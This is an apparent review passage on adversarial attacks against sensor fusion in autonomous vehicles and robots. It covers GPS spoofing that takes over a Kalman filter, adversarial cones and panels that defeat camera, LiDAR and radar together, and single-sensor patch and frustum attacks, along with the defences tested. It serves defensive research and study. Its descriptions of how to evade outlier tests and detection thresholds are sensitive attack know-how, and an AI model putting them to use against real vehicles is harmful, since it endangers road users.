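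The cart's position sensors meet this stricter condition. Even if an attacker uses the motor to change the velocity arbitrarily, two successive positions still show how fast the cart moved between them. A cart with three position sensors can therefore tolerate one corrupt sensor and a corrupt motor at the same time. Fewer than half the sensors can be under attack, but some systems can tolerate attacks on all their actuators.

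However, knowing the state does not guarantee control of the system. Fawzi and colleagues note that when an attacker controls actuators, in general no rule can still bring the system to its target. The program could compute the cart's exact position but be unable to stop the attacker from driving it into the end of the rail.

### Authenticating some of the messages

The limit of one half assumes that a compromised sensor can send false data at every step. Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied the case where some of its messages are guaranteed to be genuine. In their model, the attacker alters messages on the network between the sensors and the controller. The sender can prevent this by attaching an authentication code, which the attacker cannot forge without a secret key. But the codes take up space, and a basic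 message on the network used in many cars has room for only 64 bits of data, so authenticating every message may be impractical.

In many systems without authentication, an attacker who controls the right sensors can make the estimation error grow without limit while staying undetected. Each false reading only has to agree with the slightly wrong estimate that the previous ones produced. A genuine reading interrupts this by exposing any large accumulated error. Jovanov and Pajic proved that with authentication only at intervals, either the error stays bounded or the attack becomes detectable, even if the attacker can alter messages from all the sensors and knows which messages will carry authentication codes. In three case studies of cars, authenticating fewer than 10% of messages was enough for satisfactory control.

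Another option is to protect a few sensors permanently. Al-Eryani showed that if the protected sensors can determine the state by themselves, the system can tolerate corruption of all the others at once. In the phone network model, protecting three counters raised the number of tolerable attacks from two to six.

Neither result prevents an authenticated reading from being misleading. In Al-Eryani's example, a phone accurately reports a poor signal that its user deliberately caused, and the report passes every cryptographic check. For a VLA robot, intermittent authentication could limit tampering with images on their way to the computer, but it would not protect against a printed patch.

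### From state equations to camera images

Applying the theorem to a camera-driven robot would require a state that includes the objects in the scene, a model of how they move, and a formula for what each sensor should report in each state. Joint sensors come close to meeting these requirements, but cameras do not. An image depends on lighting, textures and everything else in view, so no simple matrix C can produce it from the position of a cup. The motion is also nonlinear and changes abruptly when the gripper touches something.

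Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends sparse observability to nonlinear motion, but it still requires a known model of the motion and the measurements. For cameras, one approach is to train a network to estimate the state from the image and then bound its error. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean et al., 2020) shows how to find a region where such a bound holds, given densely sampled training data and a sufficiently smooth relation between states and images. The bound could serve as the noise limit that the earlier results need for cameras that are not under attack. It would not cover a patched scene, because the patch changes the relation between state and image that the bound depends on.

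*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) studies controllers, including end-to-end networks, that compute commands from camera images and other sensor readings. The attacker knows how the system moves, can replace the digital images, and may also falsify the other readings. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, such an attacker can force the system into an unsafe state while no detector, statistical or learned, does much better than guessing. The false data stays undetected because the images and the other readings are consistent with the same plausible but wrong state.

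Systems that quickly become unstable without control, such as a pendulum balanced upright, are most at risk. A controller that quickly returns the system to its target can make the attack harder to detect, because the false state then settles into what looks like normal operation. In a simulation of a car with a camera and a heading sensor, the attacker falsified the readings from both, and the car drifted from the centre of its lane while two standard detectors raised no more alarms than usual.

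These conditions describe when a defence fails, but they do not establish how many cameras would be enough. Khazraei and colleagues note that the attacker may need to falsify sensors besides the camera, so a sensor out of the attacker's reach could expose the false images. They also expect attackers to need digital access to replace the images so consistently, and argue that most detectors would notice a patch designed only to cause as much disruption as possible. But the detectors in their simulations use a motion model and a separate network that estimates the state from the image, rather than the end-to-end controller's output. A VLA policy does not necessarily come with a motion model or such a network.

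Even with perfect models, a robot arm with a scene camera and a wrist camera would fail the theorem's test for one corrupt camera. Removing both cameras leaves only the joint angles, from which the robot cannot locate a cup it isn't touching. The cart with two position sensors and two velocity sensors fails the test for the same reason.

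## GPS spoofing against a self-driving car's fused position estimate

Many self-driving cars estimate their position by combining data from several sensors in a Kalman filter. Engineers choose this filter for its accuracy under ordinary noise, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy when an attacker controls one of the sensors. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) examines how such a filter behaves when one of its sources is false. The main target was the filter in Baidu Apollo, software that runs self-driving taxis in China. The paper's attack, FusionRipper, falsifies only the GPS position through GPS spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false satellite signals so that a receiver computes the wrong position.

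Apollo uses its perception software to detect obstacles, but relies on the position estimate alone to determine whether the car is in its lane. The controller steers the car to keep that estimate at the centre of the lane. If the estimate is a metre too far to the right, the car drives a metre left of centre, even if it detects every obstacle correctly.

### How the filter weights its sources

The filter has three inputs. GPS gives a position directly. LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, gives a second position when a program matches its scan to a stored map. Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation, which show how the position has changed but not where the car is.

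The filter first predicts the new position from the motion sensors. When a GPS or LiDAR position arrives, it moves the prediction part of the way towards it. For a single coordinate, the fraction is

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance stated for the new reading. (The variance is the square of the typical error.) An uncertain prediction or a reading with a small stated error gives a large K, so the reading moves the estimate further.

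A separate test screens out implausible readings. The filter treats a reading as an outlier when d²/(P + R) exceeds a threshold, usually 3.841, where d is the difference between the reading and the prediction. It then discards the reading or uses only part of it.

Suppose the GPS has a stated error of 10 centimetres. The largest false reading that passes the test depends on how uncertain the filter already is:

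| Filter's own uncertainty | Weight on GPS (K) | Largest difference accepted | Shift in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.2 | 22 cm | 4 cm |
| 20 cm | 0.8 | 44 cm | 35 cm |

When the filter's uncertainty is higher, it gives the false reading more weight and lets a larger error pass the test. In the second row, accepting the reading also reduces the filter's uncertainty from 20 to about 9 centimetres. If a correct LiDAR position with a stated error of 10 centimetres arrives next, it differs from the estimate by 35 centimetres, so it fails the test and the filter rejects it.

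### The take-over effect

Shen and colleagues found that redundant sensing protected a car using Apollo's filter most of the time. They searched for the false GPS positions that would move the position estimate furthest over ten consecutive readings. In simulated driving without sensor noise, the estimate never moved more than 7.6 centimetres, because five LiDAR positions arrived between GPS readings and corrected each small error. On a real recording, the estimate moved less than the 0.895 metres needed to leave a narrow local road in 76% of the ten-reading windows.

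In 14% of the windows, however, the error exceeded two metres. In all of these it grew exponentially, as it does when GPS is the only source of position, and the filter eventually rejected the LiDAR positions as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

The two conditions most strongly associated with a take-over were relatively high filter uncertainty at the start, with odds about 21 times higher, and a large stated error in the LiDAR positions, with odds about 12 times higher. Both occur in normal driving because of sensor noise and imperfect map matching. Weighting sources by stated confidence is sensible when their stated errors are accurate. Under attack, it reduces the weight of an uncompromised sensor that is performing poorly and gives more influence to a spoofed one with a small stated error.

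### The driving tests

The main evaluation used six recordings of real drives: one from Apollo, and three local and two highway drives from the KAIST Complex Urban dataset. The KAIST data lacked the map that Apollo's LiDAR matching needs, so the researchers assumed perfect LiDAR positions. They also chose the local recordings on which the filter was most certain. Both choices made the attack harder.

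"Drift with Devil" started an attack at every GPS reading and measured the share of attacks that pushed the estimate far enough for the car to leave the road or enter the opposite lane. On local roads, the required distances were 0.895 and 2.405 metres respectively, and they were larger on highways.

| Test | Off the road | Into the opposite lane |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result on any recording, best settings for each | 97% | 91% |
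| Average with those settings | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| Average with settings chosen on other recordings (KAIST only) | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Random false positions (Apollo only) | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The third row is the fairest measure of how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar road, because the first two rows use settings chosen after trying many on the same recording. The last row shows that the filter handles random GPS errors well, so a test with random faults would have missed the weakness.

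These tests did not let the car's steering change its later sensor readings. When the researchers added that effect to the Apollo recording, the attack's success rate fell slightly, from 98.0% to 97.0% for leaving the road and from 97.0% to 93.9% for entering the opposite lane. In a simulator running the complete Apollo system, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a traffic sign in another.

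The researchers inserted false positions into recorded or simulated data instead of spoofing a real car, partly because the law restricts GPS spoofing. Apollo's filter was the only production-grade one they could obtain, so the success rates do not carry over to other companies' cars. The take-over mechanism is more general because it follows from how a Kalman filter weights its inputs.

### Why the theorems do not apply

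FusionRipper does not contradict the theorems on redundant sensors, because Apollo's filter lacks two things they require.

The first is a rule that limits any one source's influence. The outlier test limits the error added at each step but not the total, because it compares each reading with the filter's current estimate, which earlier false readings may already have moved. Interval fusion compares the sensors' readings with one another, so earlier false readings cannot affect the comparison.

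The second is having enough sensors. Only GPS and LiDAR give a position, so one false source is half of them. Removing both leaves only the motion sensors, which cannot determine the car's position, just as velocity sensors alone could not locate the cart on its rail. A stricter rule could have detected the disagreement between GPS and LiDAR and stopped the car, but it could not always have shown which position was right.

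### Lane detection as a further source

A camera that detects lane markings can measure how far the car is from the centre of its lane. Driver-assistance systems already use this measurement for steering, but it can't replace GPS or LiDAR because it doesn't show where along the road the car is. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses the measurement to check the fused position estimate. Its system, LD3, uses a map to convert the estimate into a distance from the lane's centre and compares that with the camera's measurement.

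In normal driving, the camera-based and fused position estimates differed by less than 0.6 metres. LD3 subtracts 0.6 metres from each difference, adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 0.1 metres. The car then stops in its lane, because it has no driver to take over. While stopping, it combines the two estimates, giving less weight to whichever has shown larger deviations from the lane's centre.

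On 562 attacked traces from four recordings, LD3 detected every attack and raised no false alarms in normal driving. The car never touched a lane line before detection, and it always stopped within its lane. When the car instead braked but kept steering by the fused estimate, more than 75% of the attacks on one highway recording still succeeded, even though LD3 had detected them all. A check based on a model of the car's motion did little better than random guessing, because the model's position error exceeded a metre within one second on a winding local route.

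The way these tests simulated the attack made it easier to detect. The recordings came from normal drives, so the researchers added the attack's error to the fused estimate and an equal error in the opposite direction to the camera's measurement. This doubled the difference between the two. On a real road, an accurate camera's measurement would differ from the estimate only by the estimate's error.

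Tests with working steering avoided this problem. In four simulated scenarios, each run ten times, LD3 detected every attack and the car stopped in its lane. Without LD3, the car left the road or hit an obstacle. On a full-size test vehicle driving at 4 metres per second, the largest deviation averaged 0.36 metres with LD3. Without it, the average was 2.59 metres, and the researchers had to stop the vehicle by hand. The full-size test used exact lane positions from a map instead of a camera, so it tested the response to an attack but not lane detection.

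### What lane detection leaves open

An attacker who knows LD3's settings can stay below its threshold. A constant disagreement of 0.6 metres never raises an alarm. An idealised attacker who also exploited rare errors in lane detection could reach 1.14 metres on the local roads tested. Shen and colleagues point out that this is less than the 1.3 metres needed for the attack to succeed there. But it is more than the 0.895 metres needed on a narrower road in the FusionRipper study, so the margin depends on the width of the lane.

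The check also needs visible lane markings, so LD3 turns off where the map shows none, as at many junctions. The researchers considered this a small gap because only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts succeeded in such places. They argued that an attacker cannot control where the filter becomes uncertain.

The LD3 paper did not test simultaneous attacks on the camera and the position estimate, which it considered impractical with existing methods. It did test a known attack that uses a patch on the road to mislead lane detection. When the recorded effect of that attack was applied after an alarm, the car still stopped in its lane. The camera and the GPS receiver therefore have fairly independent weaknesses, and lane detection adds a third source for the car's sideways position. But LD3 does not take a majority vote among the three sources, and it does not check the position along the road.

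Even perfect detection of spoofing would not give the car its correct position. Shen, Won and colleagues had already warned that stopping in the middle of a highway may be dangerous, and that adding another source to correct the estimate creates a new fusion problem that may have the same weakness.

### Attacks and defences since 2023

The weakness persisted in later versions of Apollo. *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reported that Apollo had used the same type of filter from version 2.0 to 10.0. Its attack adapted the false GPS positions to the car's motion and pushed the car off the road in 82% of attempts and into the opposite lane in 73.5%. FusionRipper achieved 59.5% and 45.5% in the same comparison. The 2020 study had reported 84.3% and 74.2% for FusionRipper when it tripled the expected spoofing errors, so the success rates depend heavily on the test conditions.

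Zhang and colleagues also disputed the 2020 study's finding that the motion sensors' readings had no significant link to take-overs. In their simulations, the weight on GPS rose as the car accelerated, and the car was especially vulnerable when accelerating from a standstill or out of a turn. Cars often do both at junctions, where lane markings may be missing. This weakens the argument that an attacker cannot choose where to strike. They did not test LD3, but they made a real vehicle running Apollo hit the kerb, at low speed and with false positions inserted in software.

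LiDAR is also an unsafe reference. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes attacks on LiDAR-based localization that caused errors of 4.2 metres or more, wider than a typical lane. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents a defence that compares the LiDAR position with motion-sensor data and switches to the motion sensors when the two disagree. The defence detected the errors with more than 90% accuracy, but motion sensors can replace LiDAR only briefly because their errors accumulate.

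Authentication lets a receiver check that satellite signals are genuine. *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) combines LiDAR with GPS signals protected by Chimera, a cryptographic protocol. Europe's Galileo satellites already offer a comparable service, but most self-driving vehicles have receivers that can use neither, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026). Authentication also does not stop an attacker from recording genuine signals and replaying them.

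Aldeen and colleagues trained a vision-language model to compare the manoeuvre implied by GPS with the one shown by a camera and the car's motion sensors. It detected every false turn and every false movement of a stationary car, and 88–93% of cases in which the GPS position froze while the car kept moving. They excluded gradual drift that leaves the apparent manoeuvre unchanged, the kind of attack FusionRipper uses. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) addresses drift by tracking how the distance travelled according to GPS diverges from the distance measured by onboard sensors. It still describes subtle, continuous attacks as particularly difficult to detect, because each GPS position may look plausible on its own.

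## One object that misleads camera and LiDAR together

GPS spoofing corrupts one source and leaves the others correct, so a stricter fusion rule can at least detect the disagreement. Obstacle detection is vulnerable to a different attack because the camera and LiDAR observe the same objects. If one object misleads both sensors, the fusion rule has no correct source to use.

Designers of self-driving cars have generally assumed that no single object will mislead the camera and LiDAR together. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes the core assumption of sensor fusion as being that at least one sensor will usually be reliable. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested the security version of this assumption, that an attacker cannot corrupt every sensor at once. If that were true, some fusion rule could always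 find the obstacle by relying on an unattacked sensor.

### A traffic cone that both models miss

Earlier physical attacks on self-driving cars had each targeted one sensor. A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it barely affects a LiDAR scan. Other attacks had aimed lasers at LiDAR, but nobody had studied whether lasers could also mislead a camera's object detector. An attacker could combine two such methods, but would have to synchronise them.

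Cao and colleagues changed an object's shape but not its colour, because shape affects both sensors. A dent in a traffic cone moves the points where laser pulses strike it and changes the pixels in the camera image. The researchers moved each corner point of the object's digital surface model by at most 2 centimetres along each axis.

The researchers tested perception models from Apollo and from Autoware.AI, another open-source driving system. Both systems run one neural network on the camera image and another on the LiDAR scan, then combine the two lists of detected objects by fixed rules. They paired two LiDAR models with two camera models and counted an attack as successful only when both models in a pair missed the cone. This criterion is demanding for the attacker, but no rule for combining the lists can restore a cone that is missing from both.

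In the largest test, the researchers digitally inserted objects into recorded road scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, about the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. For each type of object, they chose 100 scenes in which the models detected the unaltered version. Both models missed the altered cone and an altered bench in every scene. They missed an altered toy car, large enough to seat a child, in 91–97% of scenes, depending on the pair of models. Three further tests used physical objects or a driving simulator.

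| Test | Unaltered object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Cone inserted into 100 recorded scenes | detected in all 100 | missed by both models in all 100 |
| Full-size 75 cm cube on a road, LiDAR only | detected in 84 of 99 scans | detected in 1 of 108 scans |
| Printed cone at 1:6.67 scale, camera and LiDAR | detected at 19 of 20 positions | missed by both models at 18 of 20 |
| Apollo in a simulator, 30 km/h | no collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

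Only the miniature test used both sensors on a physical object. It took place in a laboratory with a phone camera, at a distance equivalent to 3 to 3.5 metres on a real road. The researchers had lost access to the LiDAR-equipped car by then, and they never drove a real self-driving car at the cone because of the cost and danger. The results are therefore strong evidence that the two models share a weakness, but weaker evidence that a full-size cone would cause a crash.

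### Different physics, similar weaknesses

LiDAR supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less than it affects a camera. This difference did not help with the cone, because both sensors worked. The camera image showed the cone and the LiDAR scan contained points from its surface, but the networks that detect objects in these data both missed it.

The attack depends on finding a particular shape that neither network recognises, not just on damaging the cone. When Cao and colleagues dented the cone at random, by about the same average amount, both models missed it in only 8% of scenes. People were not misled in the same way. In an online survey, 105 drivers accepted the adversarial cone as a valid traffic cone about as often as they accepted the original.

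A camera and a LiDAR can therefore fail independently in bad light and still fail together when an object has the wrong shape.

In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) used a language model to revise the written description of a pedestrian, generated a three-dimensional figure from each version, and inserted the figures into recorded road scenes. They tested two detectors, one using only the camera and the other combining camera and LiDAR.

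The camera detector missed 5% of ordinary generated pedestrians, the fusion detector missed 20%, and both missed 1%, as expected if their failures were independent (5% of 20% is 1%). When the pedestrians were designed to mislead both detectors, the camera detector missed 68%, the fusion detector missed 96%, and both missed 64%. Independent failures at these rates would coincide 65% of the time, so the detectors still failed almost independently from one trial to the next. The attack worked by raising both failure rates at once. Multiplying the ordinary rates would therefore greatly underestimate how often both detectors fail under attack.

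These results come entirely from recorded data, and nobody built any of the figures. The two detectors also share the camera image, so they are less independent than the two models in Apollo. The fusion detector missed a fifth of the ordinary figures, so the inserted pedestrians may not have resembled real ones closely enough for it to detect them reliably.

### When adding a camera makes detection less robust

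Apollo and Autoware.AI combine finished detections by rule, and Cao and colleagues left open how well their attack would work on fusion inside a neural network. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of fusion in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, using a detector that merges image and LiDAR features before it reports any objects. They designed a single textured mesh, a digital object with a shape and a surface pattern, to hide any car in a dataset, and placed it on the roofs of cars in recorded drives.

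The researchers designed some versions of the object to mislead only the camera input or only the LiDAR input, but every version appeared in both the image and the scan. The table gives the share of previously detected cars that the network missed once the object was added.

| Detector | Input the object was designed to mislead | KITTI dataset | XENITH dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 31.9% | 23.8% |
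| Camera and LiDAR | neither (random object) | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Camera and LiDAR | camera | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Camera and LiDAR | both | 32.8% | 43.2% |

Adding the camera cut the success rate of an object designed to mislead the LiDAR from 31.9% to 8.0% on KITTI. Against an object designed to mislead both sensors, however, the fused detector did no better than LiDAR alone on KITTI, and on XENITH it missed almost twice as many cars. The camera had given the attacker a second, easier input to target. On XENITH, misleading the camera input was almost enough by itself, so an attack on learned fusion may need only one channel.

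Tu and colleagues only simulated their objects, and they left out shadows, transparency and reflective materials. Their comparison between detectors is still informative because they simulated the objects in the same way for both.

### An object that also affects radar

Cao and colleagues suggested adding radar as a third sensor, although they warned that an object's shape can change radar readings too. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) designed an attack on all three sensors. They compared it with the rooftop object of Tu and colleagues, using 100 recorded scenes and simulated radar signals. With the rooftop object, the camera model detected the car in 1% of cases and the LiDAR model in 51%, but the radar detected it every time. The system accepted a detection from any sensor, so it never missed the car.

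Zhu and colleagues designed a small cardboard panel with a printed pattern and a metal surface. The pattern misleads the camera model, and the panel misleads the LiDAR model by adding or hiding points in the scan. The metal also deflects part of the radar signal, so the echo from the car behind the panel becomes too weak to count as a detection. The radar makes this decision with a threshold, not a neural network.

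This attack had the most complete physical test. The researchers drove a car with a LiDAR, a camera and a radar towards a second car, while two drones held panels totalling about a quarter of a square metre. The LiDAR detected the second car in 97% of frames without the panels and 4% with them. The camera's rate fell from 99% to 7%, and the radar's from 100% to zero. With the panels present, at least one sensor detected the second car in only 10% of frames. None detected it from more than 15 metres away, but between 5 and 10 metres at least one did in 24% of frames. Panels attached to the second car and disguised as advertising worked about as well.

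The collisions in this study again happened only in software. Zhu and colleagues passed the recorded detections to Apollo's planning software, which stopped the car 8 metres short of the other car when the panels were absent and drove into it when they were present. A few detections at close range did not prevent the collision, because tracking software usually ignores an object until it has appeared in several frames.

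Accepting a detection from any one sensor is the rule least likely to miss an obstacle, though it also lets one false detection stop the car. The panels defeated even this rule in 90% of frames. In the terms used by the theorems on redundant sensors, the two pieces of cardboard corrupted all three sensors.

### How much harder the joint attack is

An object that misleads one detector usually does not mislead the other. When Li and colleagues designed figures against the camera detector alone, it missed 78% of them, but both detectors missed only 20%. When they designed figures against the fusion detector alone, it missed 87%, but both missed only 14%. Designing figures against both detectors raised the share that both missed to 64%, but lowered the share that the camera detector missed by ten percentage points.

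An object's position can matter as much as its appearance. On recorded scenes, the panels of Zhu and colleagues hid a car from all three sensors in 94% of cases when the researchers chose the positions carefully, and in 1% when they chose them at random. The carefully positioned panels still succeeded in about 90% of cases with errors of 15 centimetres in position and 12 degrees in orientation, and the drones' average errors were smaller.

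The attacker also needs information. Cao et al. and Zhu et al. assume full knowledge of the perception models, which an attacker could get from open-source software or by taking apart a purchased car. They also assume that the attacker can choose the road and prepare with data that resembles what the car will record there. Agent-OBJ needs only the detectors' final outputs, but it queries the detectors up to 800 times per scene.

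Keeping the models secret gives uneven protection. Objects that Cao and colleagues designed for one pair of models worked against the other pairs about 75% of the time. The rooftop object transferred poorly. When designed on XENITH, it hid 43% of cars there but only 13% on KITTI. Agent-OBJ's figures, which Li and colleagues designed on another dataset, still had a joint success rate of 59% on KITTI.

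Li and colleagues also reran the 2021 attack of Cao and colleagues on their newer detectors. They reported a joint success rate of only 20.9%, but an even lower rate of 18.6% against the camera detector alone. The two detectors cannot both miss an object more often than one of them does, so either at least one figure is wrong or the two come from different trials. The low joint rate is therefore not reliable evidence that the older attack has become much less effective. Li and colleagues also caution that the attacks in this comparison rest on different assumptions.

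How a system combines its sensors also affects how hard it is to mislead. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each sensor contributed to the result. In a system that merged finished detections, each of the three sensors contributed between 28% and 37%, so an attacker would probably have to mislead all of them. Learned fusion systems tended to depend mainly on a single sensor. In a system of this kind that combined camera and radar, the radar contributed 99%. Panels designed for six such learned systems reduced detection from 100% to 10% or less.

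### Defences the researchers tried

Cao and colleagues first tried cleaning the sensor data before the models received it. The best method, which replaces each pixel or LiDAR point with the median of its neighbours, reduced the attack's success rate with the cone from 100% to 66% without harming ordinary detection. Retraining a camera model on altered objects reduced the success rate with the bench to 69%. They considered neither result good enough and noted that attackers who know about such cleaning methods can design attacks to evade them.

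Zhu and colleagues retrained their models to be less sensitive to objects in the positions the attack exploits. All three sensors then missed the car in 50% of cases, down from 94%.

Tu and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, in which the detector trains against an attack that keeps adapting to it. Combined with a method that filters noise from the image features, this reduced the share of cars hidden by the attack on XENITH from 43.2% to 3.6%. Without an attack, average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, fell only from 84.6% to 84.0%. Tu and colleagues warn that such training targets a specific kind of attack and may not protect against others.

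Training also did less to stop false detections. The rooftop object could make the detector report cars that did not exist, sometimes far from the object, and training only reduced the share of attacks that did this from 11.8% to 7.5%. Tu and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the system matches pixels with LiDAR points. A camera captures an image in an instant, while a rotating LiDAR takes time to sweep the scene, so a pixel that shows the object can be matched with a point far behind it. Because this error arises in the fusion step, making each sensor's model more robust would not remove it.

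Cao and colleagues also proposed adding cameras and LiDARs at very different positions, since one shape may not mislead models from every angle, but they did not test this. Readings taken over time may not be independent, because they all show the same object. *AdvMTO* (2026) presents an attack that designs objects to mislead camera and LiDAR detectors even when they also use earlier frames.

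## Attacks through one sensor on learned camera and LiDAR fusion

The altered cone and the cardboard panels misled every sensor at once. Researchers have repeatedly found that corrupting the data from just one sensor is enough to mislead learned fusion, even though accurate data from the other sensor should make the attack harder.

### A patch that affects only the camera

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, attacked the camera, which looked like the less promising target because the detectors they studied get most of their information from LiDAR. One of these detectors, BEVFusion-PKU, has a mean average precision of 0.679 (out of 1) on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives. A version trained on LiDAR alone reaches 0.649 and one trained on cameras alone reaches 0.227, so adding cameras to LiDAR gains only 0.03.

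The researchers tested six fusion detectors and one camera-only detector, BEVFormer. The attacker had full knowledge of each model but did not alter the LiDAR data. The researchers digitally added patches to recorded images in two tests. In one, a 2 by 2.5 metre patch lay on the road 7 metres ahead of a car waiting at a traffic light. In the other, a 1 by 1 metre patch covered about a ninth of the rear of a vehicle ahead.

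| Detector | Accuracy on the scene, no patch | With patch on the road | Score of the vehicle ahead, no patch | With patch on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
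| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

In every model, the patch on the vehicle pushed the average detection score below 0.3, the minimum for a detection to count. It barely affected the detection of other objects. LiDAR helped a little. The score fell by 79% on average in the fusion detectors, compared with 90% in the camera-only one.

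In normal driving, one sensor added 0.03 to BEVFusion-PKU's accuracy, but an attack on that sensor could cut the accuracy by more than half. A sensor's benefit on clean data is therefore a poor guide to the harm it can do under attack. The extra sensors of OpenVLA-OFT added little to its LIBERO score, but that doesn't show that attacks on them would do little harm.

Each test used frames from a single scene, half to design the patch and half to measure its effect. The results show what an attacker can do at a chosen place after recording it in advance. The attack also had a short range. A larger road patch, 3 by 5 metres, cut accuracy by 59% at 9 metres but by only 0.3% at 10 metres.

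To test the attack physically, the researchers printed the road patch and used a phone on a tripod to photograph three people near it. They then replaced the front-camera images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs and kept the original LiDAR data. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.67 to 0.22. This is good evidence that the patch still works when printed, but the researchers did not record the scene with both sensors or test the attack on a self-driving car.

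### Where each model is vulnerable

The patch on the road affected only the two BEVFusion models, where it hid objects of every type tested, including some that were not in the scene when the researchers designed it. The other models were vulnerable mainly where the image showed an object, so an attacker had to put the patch on the object.

Cheng and colleagues trace this difference to the network that processes the image. Both BEVFusion models use a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image. Most of the others use a convolutional network, which builds its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. When they retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, the vulnerable areas shrank towards the objects. They recommend using convolutional networks because both kinds of model detect objects about equally well without an attack. But this design only restricts where a patch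 works, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

In their survey of embodied AI safety, Li and colleagues describe vision transformers as shared image encoders whose weaknesses pass to every system built on them. A robot with such an encoder might therefore also be vulnerable to a patch far from the object it handles, but results from two car detectors are weak evidence for this.

### False LiDAR points that agree with the image

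Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied the opposite case in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. Their attacker can inject up to 200 false points into the LiDAR scan but cannot alter the camera data and does not know the detection model.

A camera does protect against ordinary LiDAR spoofing, which takes no account of the image. In the first test, this attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion detectors, without any special defence. The exception, EPNet, was already unreliable, as nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

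The frustum attack bypasses this protection. A single image shows the direction of a car but not its distance, so the car could be anywhere in a pyramid-shaped region, called a frustum, that widens away from the camera. False LiDAR points inside that region are consistent with the image even if they are many metres from the real car. The attacker only needs to know roughly where the real car is.

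The attack affected all eight systems tested. Three used LiDAR alone, and the other five covered three fusion designs:

- Frustum PointNet and Frustum ConvNet use detections in the image to select part of the LiDAR scan.
- AVOD and EPNet merge features from both sensors.
- Baidu Apollo combines the finished detections from each sensor.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on KITTI recordings against every system except Apollo. For nearly every vehicle 15 to 40 metres away, at least one attack made the detector report an object at the false position. Against nearly all the detectors, the attacks needed fewer than 20 false points on average. In one example, 20 false points made the detector report a car at the wrong distance, even though the car had 238 genuine points. At 35 metres, the attack could also hide about half of the real vehicles from every detector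 except EPNet.

These figures count a vehicle as vulnerable if the attack worked with any of many combinations of distance and number of points, so an attacker with one attempt would succeed less often. In the physical demonstration, the team placed stable false points at chosen distances behind a real car, but the attacking device and the victim's LiDAR were both stationary. Apollo braked for a false object in a simulator, where the researchers replayed commands computed offline from the altered data.

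Existing defences did little to stop these attacks. CARLO let through at least 92% of the successful attacks. Shadow-Catcher let through 58–91% of those on the fusion detectors and also rejected most real objects. A third defence, LIFE, compares camera and LiDAR data directly. Hallyburton and colleagues did not run it, but argued that it would fail because it compares the data in the image plane, where the false points look correct.

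An attacker can also fool a fusion model through LiDAR alone. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, tested an attacker who knew the model and added false LiDAR points without changing the image. In simulation, 20 false points hid a car from the fusion detector MVX-Net in 39% of cases, and 200 points hid it in 99%.

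Which sensor is more vulnerable varies. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine a camera with radar. Moderate attacks on the camera severely degraded object detection and distance estimates, while attacks on the radar had smaller effects that varied with the task.

### Why the intact sensor does not prevail

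Suppose the camera's network reports a pedestrian and the LiDAR's network does not. An attacker has either added a false pedestrian to the image or hidden a real one from the LiDAR. If the car accepts a detection from either sensor, it stops for the false pedestrian, but if it requires both to agree, it drives into the real one. The reports are the same in both cases, so no rule based on them alone can always be right. This is the same limit as in interval fusion, which requires fewer than half of the sensors to be corrupt, a condition that fails when one of two is.

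A car can still notice that its camera and LiDAR disagree and raise an alarm, but Cheng and colleagues point out that it remains uncertain which sensor the car should then trust. They attribute the success of earlier LiDAR attacks on Apollo to its fusion rule, which gives more weight to LiDAR than to the camera. Reversing the weights would protect against those attacks but make attacks on the camera more effective.

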